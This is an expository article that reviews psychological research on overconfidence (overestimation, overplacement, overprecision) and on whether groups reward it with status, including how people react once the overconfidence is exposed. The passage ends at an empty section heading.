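# Why overconfident people are rewarded with status and power

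## What overconfidence, status and power mean and how they are measured

Overconfidence is a belief about one's own ability, knowledge or chances that is more favourable than the facts warrant. Psychologists and economists have studied it for decades. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) notes that researchers have used it to explain events such as wars, strikes, lawsuits, business failures and stock market bubbles. *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence* (2025), a study of 1,120 twins, lists education, social life, work and money as areas where misjudging one's own ability can do harm.

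Yet many people misjudge their own ability. In a 1981 survey by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 93% of American students and 69% of Swedish students thought they were more skilled than the median driver (described in Güner Gültekin and Akıncı, 2025, *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group*). At most half of any group can be right about that. If the error is so harmful, one would expect people to learn from experience to avoid it, or those who keep making it to lose out to competitors.

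One possible answer is that other people reward overconfidence. People who overrate themselves may seem competent, and so get listened to, promoted and followed. To test this, researchers have to specify which kinds of overconfidence and reward they mean, and much of the research has been imprecise about both.

### Three ways of being too sure

Overestimation means thinking one's performance was, or will be, better than it is in fact, like a home cook who promises dinner in half an hour and takes an hour. Overplacement means thinking one ranks higher among others than one does, as many of Svenson's drivers must have. Overprecision means being too sure that one's answer is right. A traveller who is certain of every departure time, never checks, and misses one train in five is overprecise, whether or not he thinks he is a good traveller.

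Moore and Healy found that about 64% of the published experiments they reviewed studied overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement, and that researchers routinely assumed all three had the same cause. That assumption is doubtful because overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions as tasks get harder. Moore and Healy gave 82 students eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes each. On the easy quizzes, the students averaged 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64. On the hard ones, they averaged 0.71 and thought they had scored 1.50. But people tend to think they do better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones, which is why most people call themselves good drivers but rate themselves below the median at juggling.

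Moore and Healy explain this as the result of sensible reasoning from limited information, not vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on what they expected beforehand, especially when they guess about others. Suppose a student expected everyone to score 5 on a quiz and learns that she scored 9. She cannot tell how much of the surprise to attribute to an easy quiz and how much to her having done unusually well. Her best guess of another student's score is βm + (1 − β)x, where m is the score she expected, x is the score she got, and β is the share of the variation in scores that she attributes to differences between people rather than to the quiz. If β is one half, she guesses 7. If everyone in the class scored 9 and reasoned the same way, each would believe they had beaten the average by two points. If they had all scored 1, each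 would guess that the others got 3 and believe they were below average.

The pattern has exceptions. Güner Gültekin and Akıncı asked 414 students in Istanbul to guess their instructor's favourite songs, a seemingly hard task, and the students both overestimated their success and placed themselves above their classmates. The question did not count towards their grades, so they lost nothing by giving a flattering answer. Still, it would be rash to apply a result about overplacement on an easy task to overestimation on a hard one.

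Overprecision is the most persistent form of overconfidence. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain quantities such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true value less than half the time. Researchers judge this by calibration, the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. If a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 80 of them. Calibration is different from knowledge, though. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

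### Belief, manner and report

All of these definitions concern what a person believes, which other people can't see. They can see the person's manner, such as speaking early and often, using a firm voice and not hedging. These can act as competence cues, visible behaviour from which observers infer ability. They can also hear the person report a level of confidence, such as "I'm 95% sure". Both manner and report can differ from belief. A barrister can argue firmly for a case he thinks is weak. A consultant who privately gives a project even odds of success can tell the client 90%, which is overstated confidence without a false belief. A shy student can badly overestimate how well she did in an exam and never show it.

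The distinction between overconfident belief and outward behavior matters for who gets rewarded, because a group can respond only to what it sees and hears. If a group defers to a man who overrates himself, his belief must have influenced the group through what he said or did. If someone without that belief could behave the same way, then the group is rewarding the behavior.

The difference between what people believe and what they report also matters for measurement, because researchers who want to measure the belief usually have to rely on the report. Moore and Healy therefore gave students a financial incentive to report honestly. The students divided 100% probability among the possible scores and earned 1 + 2p − w dollars, where p is the probability they gave to the actual score and w is the sum of their squared probabilities. A student who is 70% sure of scoring 8 and gives 7 the other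 30% expects to earn $1.58 if she reports those probabilities, but $1.40 if she puts 100% on 8. Exaggerating her confidence costs her only 18 cents, but an ordinary questionnaire has no financial penalty for it.

### Measuring it

The obvious measure of overconfidence is a difference score, the self-rating minus the true value. Moore and Healy measure overplacement as the lead a person believes she has over another person minus the lead she really has. If she thinks she won 8 to 6 but she and the other person tied at 7, she has overplaced herself by two points.

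Difference scores subtract actual performance from people's estimates of it. Estimates can only err upward for a student who got every question wrong and downward for one who got every question right, so weak performers tend to look overconfident partly because of the arithmetic. The subtraction can also hide a real effect. Suppose a group gives influence equally for confidence and ability, and the two vary equally from person to person. The correlation between influence and confidence *minus* ability is then zero, and a researcher would conclude that overconfidence brings no influence, even though each increase in confidence did.

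Many researchers therefore use a residual. They fit a line that predicts self-rating from actual performance across everyone in the study, and score each person by how far the self-rating lies above or below the line. Here are four invented people, with percentiles showing what share of a large class each one beats:

| Person | True percentile | Self-placed percentile | Difference | Line predicts | Residual |
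|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 35 | +15 | 25 | +10 |
| Ben | 40 | 25 | −15 | 35 | −10 |
| Chloe | 60 | 35 | −25 | 45 | −10 |
| Dev | 80 | 65 | −15 | 55 | +10 |

The best-fitting line predicts that people will place themselves at 15 plus half their true percentile. Ben and Dev both place themselves 15 points too low, but Ben's residual is negative and Dev's is positive, because someone of Dev's ability in this rather modest group would typically place himself even lower. Dev has the same residual as Ana, although she overrates herself and he underrates himself. If Ana and Dev turned out to have more influence than their ability predicts, a researcher who reads a positive residual as "overconfident" would report that overconfidence is rewarded, even though half of the evidence came from Dev, who underrates himself.

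The residual therefore measures confidence with ability held constant. Researchers can use it to test whether, among equally able people, the more confident ones do better. To test whether people who overrate themselves do better than people who see themselves accurately, they would also need to know what level of confidence is accurate, which the residual does not provide. In *Identifying the Effects of Unjustified Confidence versus Overconfidence*, Parker and Stone (2010) call the difference score "overconfidence" and confidence after controlling for knowledge "unjustified confidence". They show that the two measures can lead to different conclusions when researchers use them to predict other outcomes.

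A ten-question quiz is a noisy test of ability, and people know things about themselves that it misses. Some of the confidence that remains after researchers control for the quiz score may therefore be justified, and a group that listens to the confident person may be responding to real skill.

The over-claiming method avoids the problem of establishing a person's true score. Researchers give people a list of names, terms or events, some of them invented, and ask which ones they know. Any claim to know an invented item is an error, but its cause is harder to tell. The person may honestly misremember, tick "yes" to everything, or be trying to impress. Someone trying to impress may overstate their knowledge without holding a false belief about it.

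In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) built a task, based on a series of images, in which people's estimates of how well they did are unrelated to how well they actually did. A high estimate therefore reflects unfounded confidence. Across studies with 1,293 participants, scores on this task were more stable on retesting than scores on ordinary overestimation tasks, and they also predicted over-claiming. However, a person's confidence about puzzling images may not predict their confidence in a setting such as a budget meeting.

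### Are some people simply overconfident?

A company can only promote "the overconfident" if some people consistently overrate themselves, from day to day and from task to task. In Moore and Healy's quizzes, overprecision was very consistent within a person (a reliability of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but overestimation and overplacement were not (0.21 and 0.29).

Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested whether overconfidence is a stable trait by having baseball fans predict games, solve visual puzzles and guess strangers' weights from photographs, among other tasks. They found some stability across tasks and over time, and called the evidence for a trait mixed. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) see more support for a trait. They agree that correlations between single measures are usually modest, but using the statistical methods of personality research,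 they find a "core overconfidence" that all three forms share and that persists over long periods. Both can be right, because a weak common tendency may show up clearly once researchers pool enough noisy measurements. The twin study points to something similar. It estimates the heritability of overestimation at about 19% and of overplacement at about 17%, and attributes most of the rest to circumstances particular to the individual, a category that in twin research also includes measurement error.

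A weak tendency is little help to someone choosing a leader based on one meeting, because a person who overrated himself in that meeting may overrate himself no more than average in the next.

### Status and power

Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *The Self-Reinforcing Nature of Social Hierarchy*, define power as control over valued resources and status as the respect one has in the eyes of others. An official who decides on visas has power over applicants who may not respect him, while a retired surgeon whom former colleagues still call for advice has status but no power. People who have one often have the other, and Magee and Galinsky argue that each tends to perpetuate itself, since power leads people to act in ways that keep it and people expect more of those who already have status. If so, someone who gains status or power through a mistaken first impression could keep it after others see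 the mistake.

Researchers usually measure status by asking the people who confer it. Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, had employees rate colleagues on statements such as "I respect" and "I admire" this person, reasoning that status exists in other people's minds. Power is easier to observe from outside, through job titles, budgets and the right to hire and fire.

People can also gain influence through either prestige or dominance. They gain prestige when others defer to them freely because they seem to have something to offer, which is close to what Choi and Anderson mean by status. Dominance is influence over people who give way because they fear the consequences of resisting. Overconfidence might help with either. An engineer who overrates his skill may persuade colleagues to seek his advice, and a man who overrates his strength may scare off a rival who would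 have beaten him.

For the prestige route, though, groups want to see both that a person is able and that he will use his ability for their benefit. Choi and Anderson found that employees gave somewhat less status to colleagues who appeared to crave it, mainly because they thought them selfish. A confident person who seems to be after the top job may therefore look selfish enough to cancel out the status he gains by seeming skilled.

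### Why people might be overconfident at all

Researchers have offered three broad explanations for overconfidence. The first is that it protects self-esteem, because people like to think well of themselves and it hurts not to. The second is that it is a thinking error that people make when they have poor information or search their memories mostly for evidence that they are right. Moore and Healy's account of the quizzes is of this second kind and doesn't assume any motive.

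The remaining explanation is that overconfidence brings social gains. In its best-known version, status-enhancement theory, overconfidence is common because it helps people gain status. In evolutionary versions, it helps them win contests over resources. These explanations are compatible with the others. A person could become overconfident through bad information and stay that way because colleagues responded well to it. But only the social explanation depends on how other people react, and it fails if groups can tell overconfident people from able ones and treat them accordingly.

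## Group experiments on whether overconfidence earns status

Status-enhancement theory claims that people who overrate themselves end up with more respect and influence than equally able people who don't, and that people overrate themselves partly because they want that respect and influence. Either claim could be true without the other. In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) tested the first claim in four studies and the second in two more.

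The experiments started from an old idea in the sociology of small groups, that people who share a task try to give influence to whoever can help them succeed. But ability is hard to see. Even when people know each other well, their ratings of each other's intelligence match test scores only modestly, so they rely on visible behaviour such as a steady voice or apparent ease with the task. *Overconfidence and the Attainment of Status in Groups* (Anderson and Brion, 2010), a working paper that came before the article, adds that people who believe they are good at something tend to behave like people who really are, and the group takes this behaviour as evidence of skill.

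### Overconfident partners and teammates

In Study 1, 76 students first worked alone to locate cities on a map and estimated how they ranked against other students. They then repeated the task in pairs, and each student privately rated the other's competence and status. Anderson and colleagues measured overconfidence as a residual, or confidence with ability held constant.

Students' overconfidence had a correlation of 0.36 with their partners' ratings of their competence, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Actual ability had a correlation of 0.39. For status, the correlations were 0.26 for overconfidence and 0.33 for ability. Partners therefore gave students almost as much credit for excess confidence as for skill. But overconfidence accounted for only about 7% of the differences in status between students, and ability for about 11%. With only 76 students, the true correlation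 between overconfidence and status could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.46, even before accounting for partners' influence on each other.

The working paper describes a similar study, not included in the 2012 article, in which 104 students looked at photographs of ten strangers and rated each stranger's personality on ten items. A rating counted as correct if it fell within half a point of the stranger's true score. After each photograph, the students estimated their percentile among students at their university. Each student then worked with a partner they had never met to judge five strangers. Overconfidence correlated 0.42 with the partner's rating of the student's competence and 0.21 with status.

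Anderson and Brion found that for every three percentile points by which students overestimated their own rank, their partners placed them about one point higher in competence. On that estimate, a student of median ability who thinks she is at the 80th percentile would seem to her partner about 11 points more competent than an equally able student who places herself correctly.

The link between overconfidence and status fell almost to zero (0.02) once Anderson and Brion took the competence ratings into account. They conclude that overconfident students had more say because their partners thought they were good at the task. That fits the theory, but the same partner rated both competence and status within minutes. A student who had gone along with a partner's answers might have given that partner a high competence rating afterwards to make sense of having done so.

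Some of the apparent overconfidence may also have been real skill that the photograph test didn't measure. The test's reliability was only 0.67, so roughly a third of the variation in students' scores was noise.

Study 2 avoids this problem by measuring over-claiming, which is claiming to know things that don't exist and so can't reflect real knowledge. The participants were 243 MBA students who worked in 48 teams over seven weeks. They marked the historical names, events and works they knew on a list that included invented items such as "Bonnie Prince Lorenzo". The students who claimed to recognise more of the invented items had higher status among their teammates at the end of the seven weeks.

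A student who bluffs on a questionnaire may also bluff in team meetings. Study 2 is good evidence that people who claim too much can do well in a team for almost two months, but it is weaker evidence about whether they believed their own claims.

The second unpublished study was longer. Anderson and Brion randomly assigned 111 business students to teams of four or five, and each team spent 15 weeks studying a real organisation and reporting on it. At the start, the students compared themselves with others at their university on academic ability, intellectual self-confidence and the ability to reach personal goals. Anderson and Brion counted as overconfidence the part of each student's self-assessment that their grade average didn't explain. A student one standard deviation higher in overconfidence ended the term 0.19 standard deviations higher in status and 0.29 higher in rated competence.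 (A standard deviation measures the typical spread between people.) Cheerful people might be both overconfident and popular, but controlling for positive mood did not change the results.

The competence result is weaker than it looks because three of the six qualities on which teammates rated one another were ones on which the students had also rated themselves, including "intellectually self-confident". Part of the correlation may arise just because confident people look confident. The status result doesn't have this flaw, because teammates rated status by judging who received respect, who led, who should have led and who contributed.

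Teammates also agreed far more about status than about competence. Who was being rated explained about 51% of the variation in status ratings, but only 12% for competence. So after a whole term of working together, team members still had little shared view of who was competent. This supports the idea that ability is hard to see, but it also raises the possibility that status makes people seem competent, rather than the reverse. Everyone can see who ran the meetings, and may assume that person is competent.

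### Giving people false confidence

None of these studies can rule out that confident students earned status through some other quality, such as charm or a liking for talk. Study 3 addressed this by randomly varying participants' confidence.

Eighty students did the photograph task. Halfway through, the experimenters told a random half of them that they had answered 37 out of 50 correctly. Nobody in the earlier photograph study had scored above 26 at that stage. The other students learned their true scores, which averaged 8.8. The experimenters explained that 8 was no better than guessing and 32 was extremely good. Each student with a false score then worked with a student who had a true one. The experimenters told both students not to reveal their scores, and an experimenter stayed in the room to make sure they didn't. When asked afterwards, no student said they had suspected that the feedback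 was false.

Partners gave the students with false scores an average status rating of 4.74 out of 7 and the students with true scores 4.10, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. They also rated the students with false scores as more competent, by a similar margin. Because the students received true or false scores at random, differences in skill or personality can't explain the gap. Study 3 is therefore the best evidence that overconfidence can raise a person's status.

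But the feedback did not create overconfidence in the way one might assume. The working paper gives the students' estimates of their own percentile before and after they heard their scores:

| | False high score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 61.6 | 61.2 |
| After feedback | 62.8 | 57.1 |

Both groups began by placing themselves well above average. The false praise raised one group's estimate by about one point, while being told the truth lowered the other's by four. In effect, the experiment left the first group overconfident and reduced the second group's overconfidence.

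This is still a comparison between more and less overconfident people, and the less overconfident ones ended up with lower status. But we can't tell from it whether overconfidence raised status or disappointment lowered it. Someone who has just learned that he did about as well as random guessing may go quiet and leave his partner to take charge. The experiment had no third group that received no feedback, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

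The size of the effect is another reason to think that the feedback changed something besides self-placement. After the feedback, the groups ranked themselves less than six percentile points apart. In the earlier photograph study, a difference of that size went with a gap in rated competence of about a sixth of a standard deviation. In Study 3 the gap was more than four times as large. Perhaps the percentile question was too coarse to measure how much the students' beliefs had changed. Or perhaps the feedback affected their mood or their willingness to speak without changing their beliefs much.

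The pairing creates a further difficulty. Each pair combined a student who had just received a false high score with one who had just received a true, discouraging score, and the two rated each other. A student who thinks he is hopeless at reading faces has reason to assume that his partner is better, whatever the partner does. The ratings might therefore differ because of what the raters believed about themselves. The experimenters could have checked this by including some pairs in which both students received the same kind of feedback.

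The status measure in this experiment left out respect. The original scale had four items, covering respect and admiration, influence over decisions, leadership, and contribution. Anderson and Brion dropped the first item in Study 3 because answers to it had little to do with answers to the other three. The gap between 4.74 and 4.10 therefore reflects how much students steered their pair's decisions, and a student could well have followed a confident partner's lead without admiring him.

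### How confidence reaches an observer

If overconfident people seem competent, they must be doing something that other people notice. Study 4 looked for this behaviour using lens analysis, a method the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge things they can't perceive directly. A shopper can't see whether a melon is ripe, for example, but she can smell it and press it. Her judgement will be good if smell and softness indicate ripeness and she relies on them.

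The method uses visible cues to link a person's inner trait, here overconfidence or actual competence, to how competent the person seemed to others. Anderson and colleagues coded ten cues in the behaviour of 120 people. For each cue, the analysis estimates how strongly the trait predicts the cue and how strongly the cue predicts the observer's judgement.

Observers can use a cue to judge a trait only if the trait correlates with the cue and the cue correlates with their judgments. Suppose overconfidence correlates 0.4 with speaking time, and speaking time correlates 0.5 with seeming competent. In the simplest case, speaking time then contributes 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, to the correlation between overconfidence and seeming competent. If able people speak no more than anyone else, the correlation between ability and speaking time is zero, so the product is zero too, and observers can't learn anything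 about ability from speaking time, however much they rely on it.

In Study 4, people tended to seem more competent if they spoke more, used a confident and factual tone, offered information and answers, and appeared calm and relaxed. Overconfident people did more of these things. Actual competence predicted none of the study's ten cues, so observers who relied on them mistook confidence for competence.

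These cues are also quite ordinary and don't involve boasting. Colleagues may see someone who answers first in a relaxed voice as a useful member of the group, which helps explain why overconfidence doesn't automatically put people off.

The ten cues were not linked to competence, but groups may still have some way of detecting ability. In Study 1, partners' ratings of competence did track ability, with a correlation of 0.39. Partners may have judged the quality of the reasons people gave, which a tally of speaking time and tone doesn't measure. For example, if someone explains that one city must lie north of another because of the climate, a partner can check that reason.

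The lens analysis also does not establish causation, because the same interaction produced both the cues and the impressions. A person whose partner defers to him early on has more room to talk and more reason to relax, so some of the behaviour associated with seeming competent may result from being seen that way. To test this, researchers would have to control the cues, for instance by having an actor give the same answers in a hesitant voice and in a firm one.

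Such an experiment would also show whether people respond the same way to someone who acts confident without overestimating themselves. Anderson and Brion think that the students in their own studies sincerely believed their high estimates, since they gave them in private and knew that no other participant would see them. But they acknowledge that they can't be certain, since some students may have reported what they wished were true and presented themselves to their partners the same way.

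### Whether wanting status makes people overconfident

The last two studies tested the theory's second claim. In Study 5, people who desired status more also overplaced themselves more on a task. In Study 6, Anderson and colleagues experimentally increased the desire for status, which made people more overconfident.

*Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues, 2026) repeated Study 5 as a registered report. In this format, a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers have any results, which stops them from choosing an analysis because it gives the answer they hoped for. The repeat again found that people with a stronger desire for status were more overconfident. The link was modest, but it appeared with both the original questionnaire about this desire and a different one. A person one standard deviation higher in the desire for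 status was 0.19 standard deviations higher in overconfidence with the original questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.28) and 0.31 higher with the other (0.22 to 0.39).

This replicates the finding that people who want status tend to overrate themselves, but it doesn't show whether overrating themselves earns them status.

The correlation also doesn't fully establish that wanting status leads people to inflate their opinion of themselves. People who already think highly of themselves might come to feel that they deserve status, or people who want to be admired might give researchers flattering answers about themselves, as they would anyone else.

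To test whether desire for status causes overconfidence, Mayiwar and colleagues placed people in either a competitive or a cooperative group setting in a further experiment. As they expected, competition made people want status more, by 0.34 standard deviations. People who wanted status more were also more overconfident (0.38), but the competitive setting had no direct effect on overconfidence. The effect of competition on desire for status is causal because the researchers assigned people to the settings. They didn't assign levels of desire, so the link between desire and overconfidence is only a correlation. Multiplying the two figures implies that competition raises overconfidence by about 0.13, an effect that would be easy to miss. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it doesn't independently confirm that wanting status makes people overconfident, which was the main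 point of Study 6.

Other research suggests that dominance, a related trait, works in a similar way. Belotelova and Martin (2025), in *Confidence does not equal competence*, report that socially dominant people are more confident in their decisions but no more accurate. Anderson and Gavin Kilduff had previously found that people with dominant personalities gained influence in task groups because the others wrongly thought them more competent. Some of the apparent reward for overconfidence may therefore be a reward for the dominant personality that tends to come with it. Study 3 suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since false feedback can't change anyone's personality.

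The theory also has an internal tension. If people overrate themselves because they want status, their ambition will often show. Choi and Anderson found that employees gave less status to colleagues who seemed to crave it, so overconfidence works best for people who want status but don't appear to.

### Which groups and which tasks

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Studies 1 to 4, which test whether overconfidence earns status. For *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, the FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online register of repeated studies, lists only the replication by Mayiwar and colleagues. The two extra studies in the working paper offer some support, because their correlations between overconfidence and status (0.21 and 0.19) are close to the 0.26 in Study 1. But two of the same researchers ran them with similar methods, and both results only just passed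 the usual threshold for statistical significance. The three small studies together are better evidence than one alone, but they can't replace a large study by a team with no stake in the theory.

Most of the participants were students. In the working paper's three studies, they were undergraduates in their early twenties at a university on the American West Coast, and those in the pair studies took part for course credit. They had little to lose by following the wrong person. Anderson and Brion concede that members of a real work team might be more sceptical of a very confident colleague when their own jobs depend on the result. They still expect the finding to hold in organisations, because competence is often hard to judge there too.

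Groups outside universities also seem to give influence to people who don't know more than the other members. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* studied 30 established community groups in Cornwall, England. Members answered a quiz alone and then had to agree on every answer as a group. The groups had clear hierarchies, but members' places in them were unrelated to how much they knew about the quiz topics. This makes it more plausible that groups misjudge ability in ordinary life, though it doesn't show that overconfidence is the cause.

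Whether overconfidence earns status in these experiments may depend more on the task than on the participants. In the first photograph study, the students averaged about 17 correct ratings out of 100. Random guessing would get about 16, by the benchmark given in Study 3. Some students did consistently better than others, but the typical student barely beat chance and received no feedback that might have told her so. Her partner could hardly have judged her ability from her answers, and so had little besides her confidence to judge by.

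Many real decisions can't be judged for years, such as a committee's choice between two ten-year strategies. Other work can be judged quickly, because a translator's colleagues can read the translation and a chess player's teammates see him lose. The psychologists William Swann and Robin Ely found in 1984 that people's views of themselves influenced others only when those others were unsure what to think of them. By that logic, overconfidence should bring less status where results are quick and public. Experiments that reveal people's overconfidence to their groups test this more directly.

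Anderson and Brion looked for circumstances in which the effect was weaker. They checked whether overconfidence helped women less than men, since earlier research had found that people judge assertive women more harshly, whether it failed to help people with very little ability, and whether able partners were better at recognizing it. They found no sign of any of these differences. But they could easily have missed a real one, because detecting a difference between two effects takes far more data than detecting a single effect, and these studies had 52 pairs, 40 pairs and 23 teams.

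The results also provide little evidence about extreme overconfidence. In the first photograph study, students placed themselves at the 58th percentile on average, and most estimates were within about 14 points of that. The students tended to overrate themselves slightly, and hardly any can have thought they were exceptional. The status benefit may level off or reverse for people who think they are the best in the room at everything.

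The effect may also reverse when people overrate their standing in the group. In two earlier studies, Anderson and other colleagues found that groups disliked and shut out members who thought they had more status than the others granted them. A new employee who overrates her skill at spreadsheets offers the group something it wants, even if she can't deliver all of it, but if she overrates her rank, she is asking for deference the group hasn't agreed to give.

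Anderson and colleagues say that justified confidence earns status in the same way as overconfidence. They don't claim that groups prefer overconfidence. People who are rightly sure of themselves show the same cues and get the same credit for them, and overconfident people benefit because others can't tell the difference. An able person who knows she is able should do better than an equally confident but less able person, because she gains from her skill as well as her confidence.

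Able people who are unsure of themselves risk losing out. In Study 1, overconfidence and ability correlated almost equally with seeming competent. A student whose ability was one standard deviation above average, and whose confidence was typical for that ability, would have seemed only slightly more competent than a student of average ability who was one standard deviation more confident than his ability warranted. If the abler student was also less confident than was typical for her ability, her partner would probably have judged her the less competent of the two.

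## What happens when overconfidence is exposed

In most of the status experiments, participants never found out how good the confident people really were. A student who wrongly convinced her partner that she could read strangers' faces was still believed when the session ended. At work, results usually arrive eventually. If colleagues then think less of someone who promised too much than of someone who promised little, overconfidence could lose a person more status over a year than it gained them in the first week.

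Psychologists have tested how people react to exposed overconfidence by letting them form an impression of someone and then telling them how that person performed. For several years the results conflicted. People who judged witnesses turned against those who had been confident but wrong, while members of small groups did not seem to hold overconfidence against one another.

### Witnesses who were sure and wrong

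Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues ran two experiments on testimony for *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In one, described in the magazine *The Psychologist*, people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible.

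People doubted what the confident witness said about the accident because of her mistake, even though the mistake was about something else. The researchers' explanation is that listeners judge calibration, or how well a witness's confidence matches her accuracy. A witness who was unsure about the thing she got wrong has shown that she knows when she might be mistaken, so listeners have some reason to believe her when she is certain. When a witness is sure of everything, they can't use her confidence to tell which of her memories are accurate.

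In a follow-up study, *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) had people choose between two opposing witnesses to an accident. Whom people believed depended on whether a witness had been justified in believing what she said. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. A confident witness who had made an understandable mistake regained her credibility.

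Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, tested this more fully. In their experiments, confident speakers who turned out to be wrong regained trust if they had strong evidence. They give the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the right one has an identical twin. Confident speakers who turned out to be right lost trust if their evidence was weak, as the witness might if camera footage showed that he had only ever seen the back of the passenger's head. So a lucky guess doesn't fully protect an overconfident person if someone asks how he knew. Outside the laboratory, people often see the result but never learn what evidence the prediction was based on.

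Keeping track of calibration also takes effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney, Small and colleagues, 2011) compared adults with children aged five and six. According to *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a later paper on preschoolers, each of two witnesses got one fact right and one wrong. One witness was confident about both, while the other was confident only about the fact she got right. Both then confidently made further statements. Adults believed the better-calibrated witness, but the children believed the one who had been confident throughout, as did adults who had to do a second task at the same time. A manager answering email during a meeting may judge speakers the way those distracted adults did.

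The penalty also applies outside courtrooms. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which people preferred confident job applicants to modest ones. When people learned that the confident applicants had exaggerated a crucial skill, they passed them over, even though both groups of applicants were equally skilled.

### Why one error can cost a confident speaker more

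People who don't resent boasting could still react this way just by reasoning sensibly about who is likely to be skilled, as an invented example shows.

Suppose half of all speakers are skilled, and that skilled speakers sound confident 80% of the time and unskilled speakers 40% of the time. The chance that a speaker who sounds confident is skilled is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. For a speaker who does not, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. A listener who knows nothing else about the speakers is right to prefer the confident one, even though one in three confident speakers is unskilled.

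Now suppose the listener can check a claim. Skilled speakers know when they are on firm ground, so they are wrong only 5% of the time when they sound confident and 40% of the time when they sound cautious. Unskilled speakers are wrong half the time, however they sound. If a confident speaker makes an error, the chance that he is skilled becomes

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.04 / 0.24 = 0.17.

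If a cautious speaker makes an error, it becomes

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.38 = 0.21.

After one error, the listener's estimate of the probability that a speaker is skilled falls from 0.67 to 0.17 for the confident speaker, but only from 0.25 to 0.21 for the cautious one. The cautious speaker now ranks slightly higher. The drop is larger for the confident speaker because skilled people hardly ever make confident errors. Among cautious speakers, the skilled are wrong nearly as often as the unskilled (40% of the time against 50%), so the listener learns little from an error.

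Even so, an unskilled speaker in this example benefits from sounding confident. Half of his claims are right, and a confident claim that is right raises the listener's estimate to 0.79. Across right and wrong claims, the estimate averages 0.48 if he sounds confident and 0.25 if he sounds cautious. If he always keeps the same manner and the listener remembers every result, caution doesn't produce a higher average until the fourth claim, and then the difference is slight (0.24 against 0.23). The threat of exposure would discourage him from bluffing only if he expected the same people to check his claims several times.

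The example also assumes that skilled speakers sound confident more often than unskilled ones, and some listeners doubt this. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappears when the situation is highly certain. A reflective listener may think that someone who is 95% sure of next year's oil price doesn't understand how oil prices behave, but wouldn't think someone ignorant for being 95% sure that the sun will rise tomorrow.

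Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, explain the penalty differently. In their view, a confident statement works a little like a guarantee. The speaker accepts that her reputation will suffer if the message proves unreliable, and this gives listeners a reason to believe her. Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, similarly hold that the more strongly a speaker commits to a message, the more she is penalized if it proves unreliable.

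In three of their four experiments, Vullioud and colleagues gave participants the same advice from a confident and an unconfident sender. Participants were more likely to follow the confident sender, but after the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident sender more. This result would also follow from the calibration account.

In two of the experiments, some participants chose between senders who differed in confidence, and others between senders who differed in competence. When they learned that the advice they had followed was bad, trust in the confident sender fell further than trust in the competent one. This fits the idea of confidence as a guarantee. A patient who trusts a specialist because of her training still has that reason to trust her after one mistake, but if he trusted a stranger only because the stranger sounded certain, the mistake leaves him with no reason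 to keep doing so.

### Groups that did not punish overconfidence

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, who had all worked on the original status experiments, got a different result in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (2013). They ran three studies in which people did discover one another's real ability.

Part of this work measured overconfidence as it arose naturally in groups. Members who displayed confidence had higher status at first, when the others didn't know whether their ability justified it. The others then received clear, objective information about how each member had performed, but still did not penalise members for having been overconfident.

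A group can respond to results without punishing overconfidence. As an invented example, suppose that one standard deviation of confidence adds 3 points of status both before and after the group sees the results, while one standard deviation of ability adds 2 points before and 5 after. A member who is one standard deviation more confident than a teammate and one standard deviation worse at the task starts 1 point ahead (3 − 2) and ends 2 points behind (3 − 5). He falls behind because the group has learned that he is less able. An equally able but less confident member would rank lower still.

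In the other studies, Kennedy and colleagues varied how confident someone seemed by changing the person's tone of voice and posture. People again gave higher status to those who acted confident, and did not penalize them for overconfidence after learning their actual performance.

However, finding no penalty is weaker than finding a lasting gain. For example, if one of two equally able colleagues overrates herself, she might start ten points ahead in status. If her lead shrinks to three points once their actual performance is known, she has a lasting gain. If it shrinks to nothing, she has neither a gain nor a penalty. She is penalized only if she ends up behind the colleague who saw herself accurately.

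The three studies provide evidence that people are not penalized when their overconfidence is exposed, but it is less clear whether the studies show a lasting gain in status. Tenney and colleagues report in one place that people who acted confident kept higher status after exposure, and in another that their status was no lower than that of people who saw themselves accurately.

Overconfidence could still benefit people even if the status it brings doesn't last. The colleague who has a ten-point lead from January until June may use it to get a promotion that she keeps after the lead is gone. But this argument depends on what she could do with the lead while she had it, which a study of a single session can't measure.

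### Saying it and showing it

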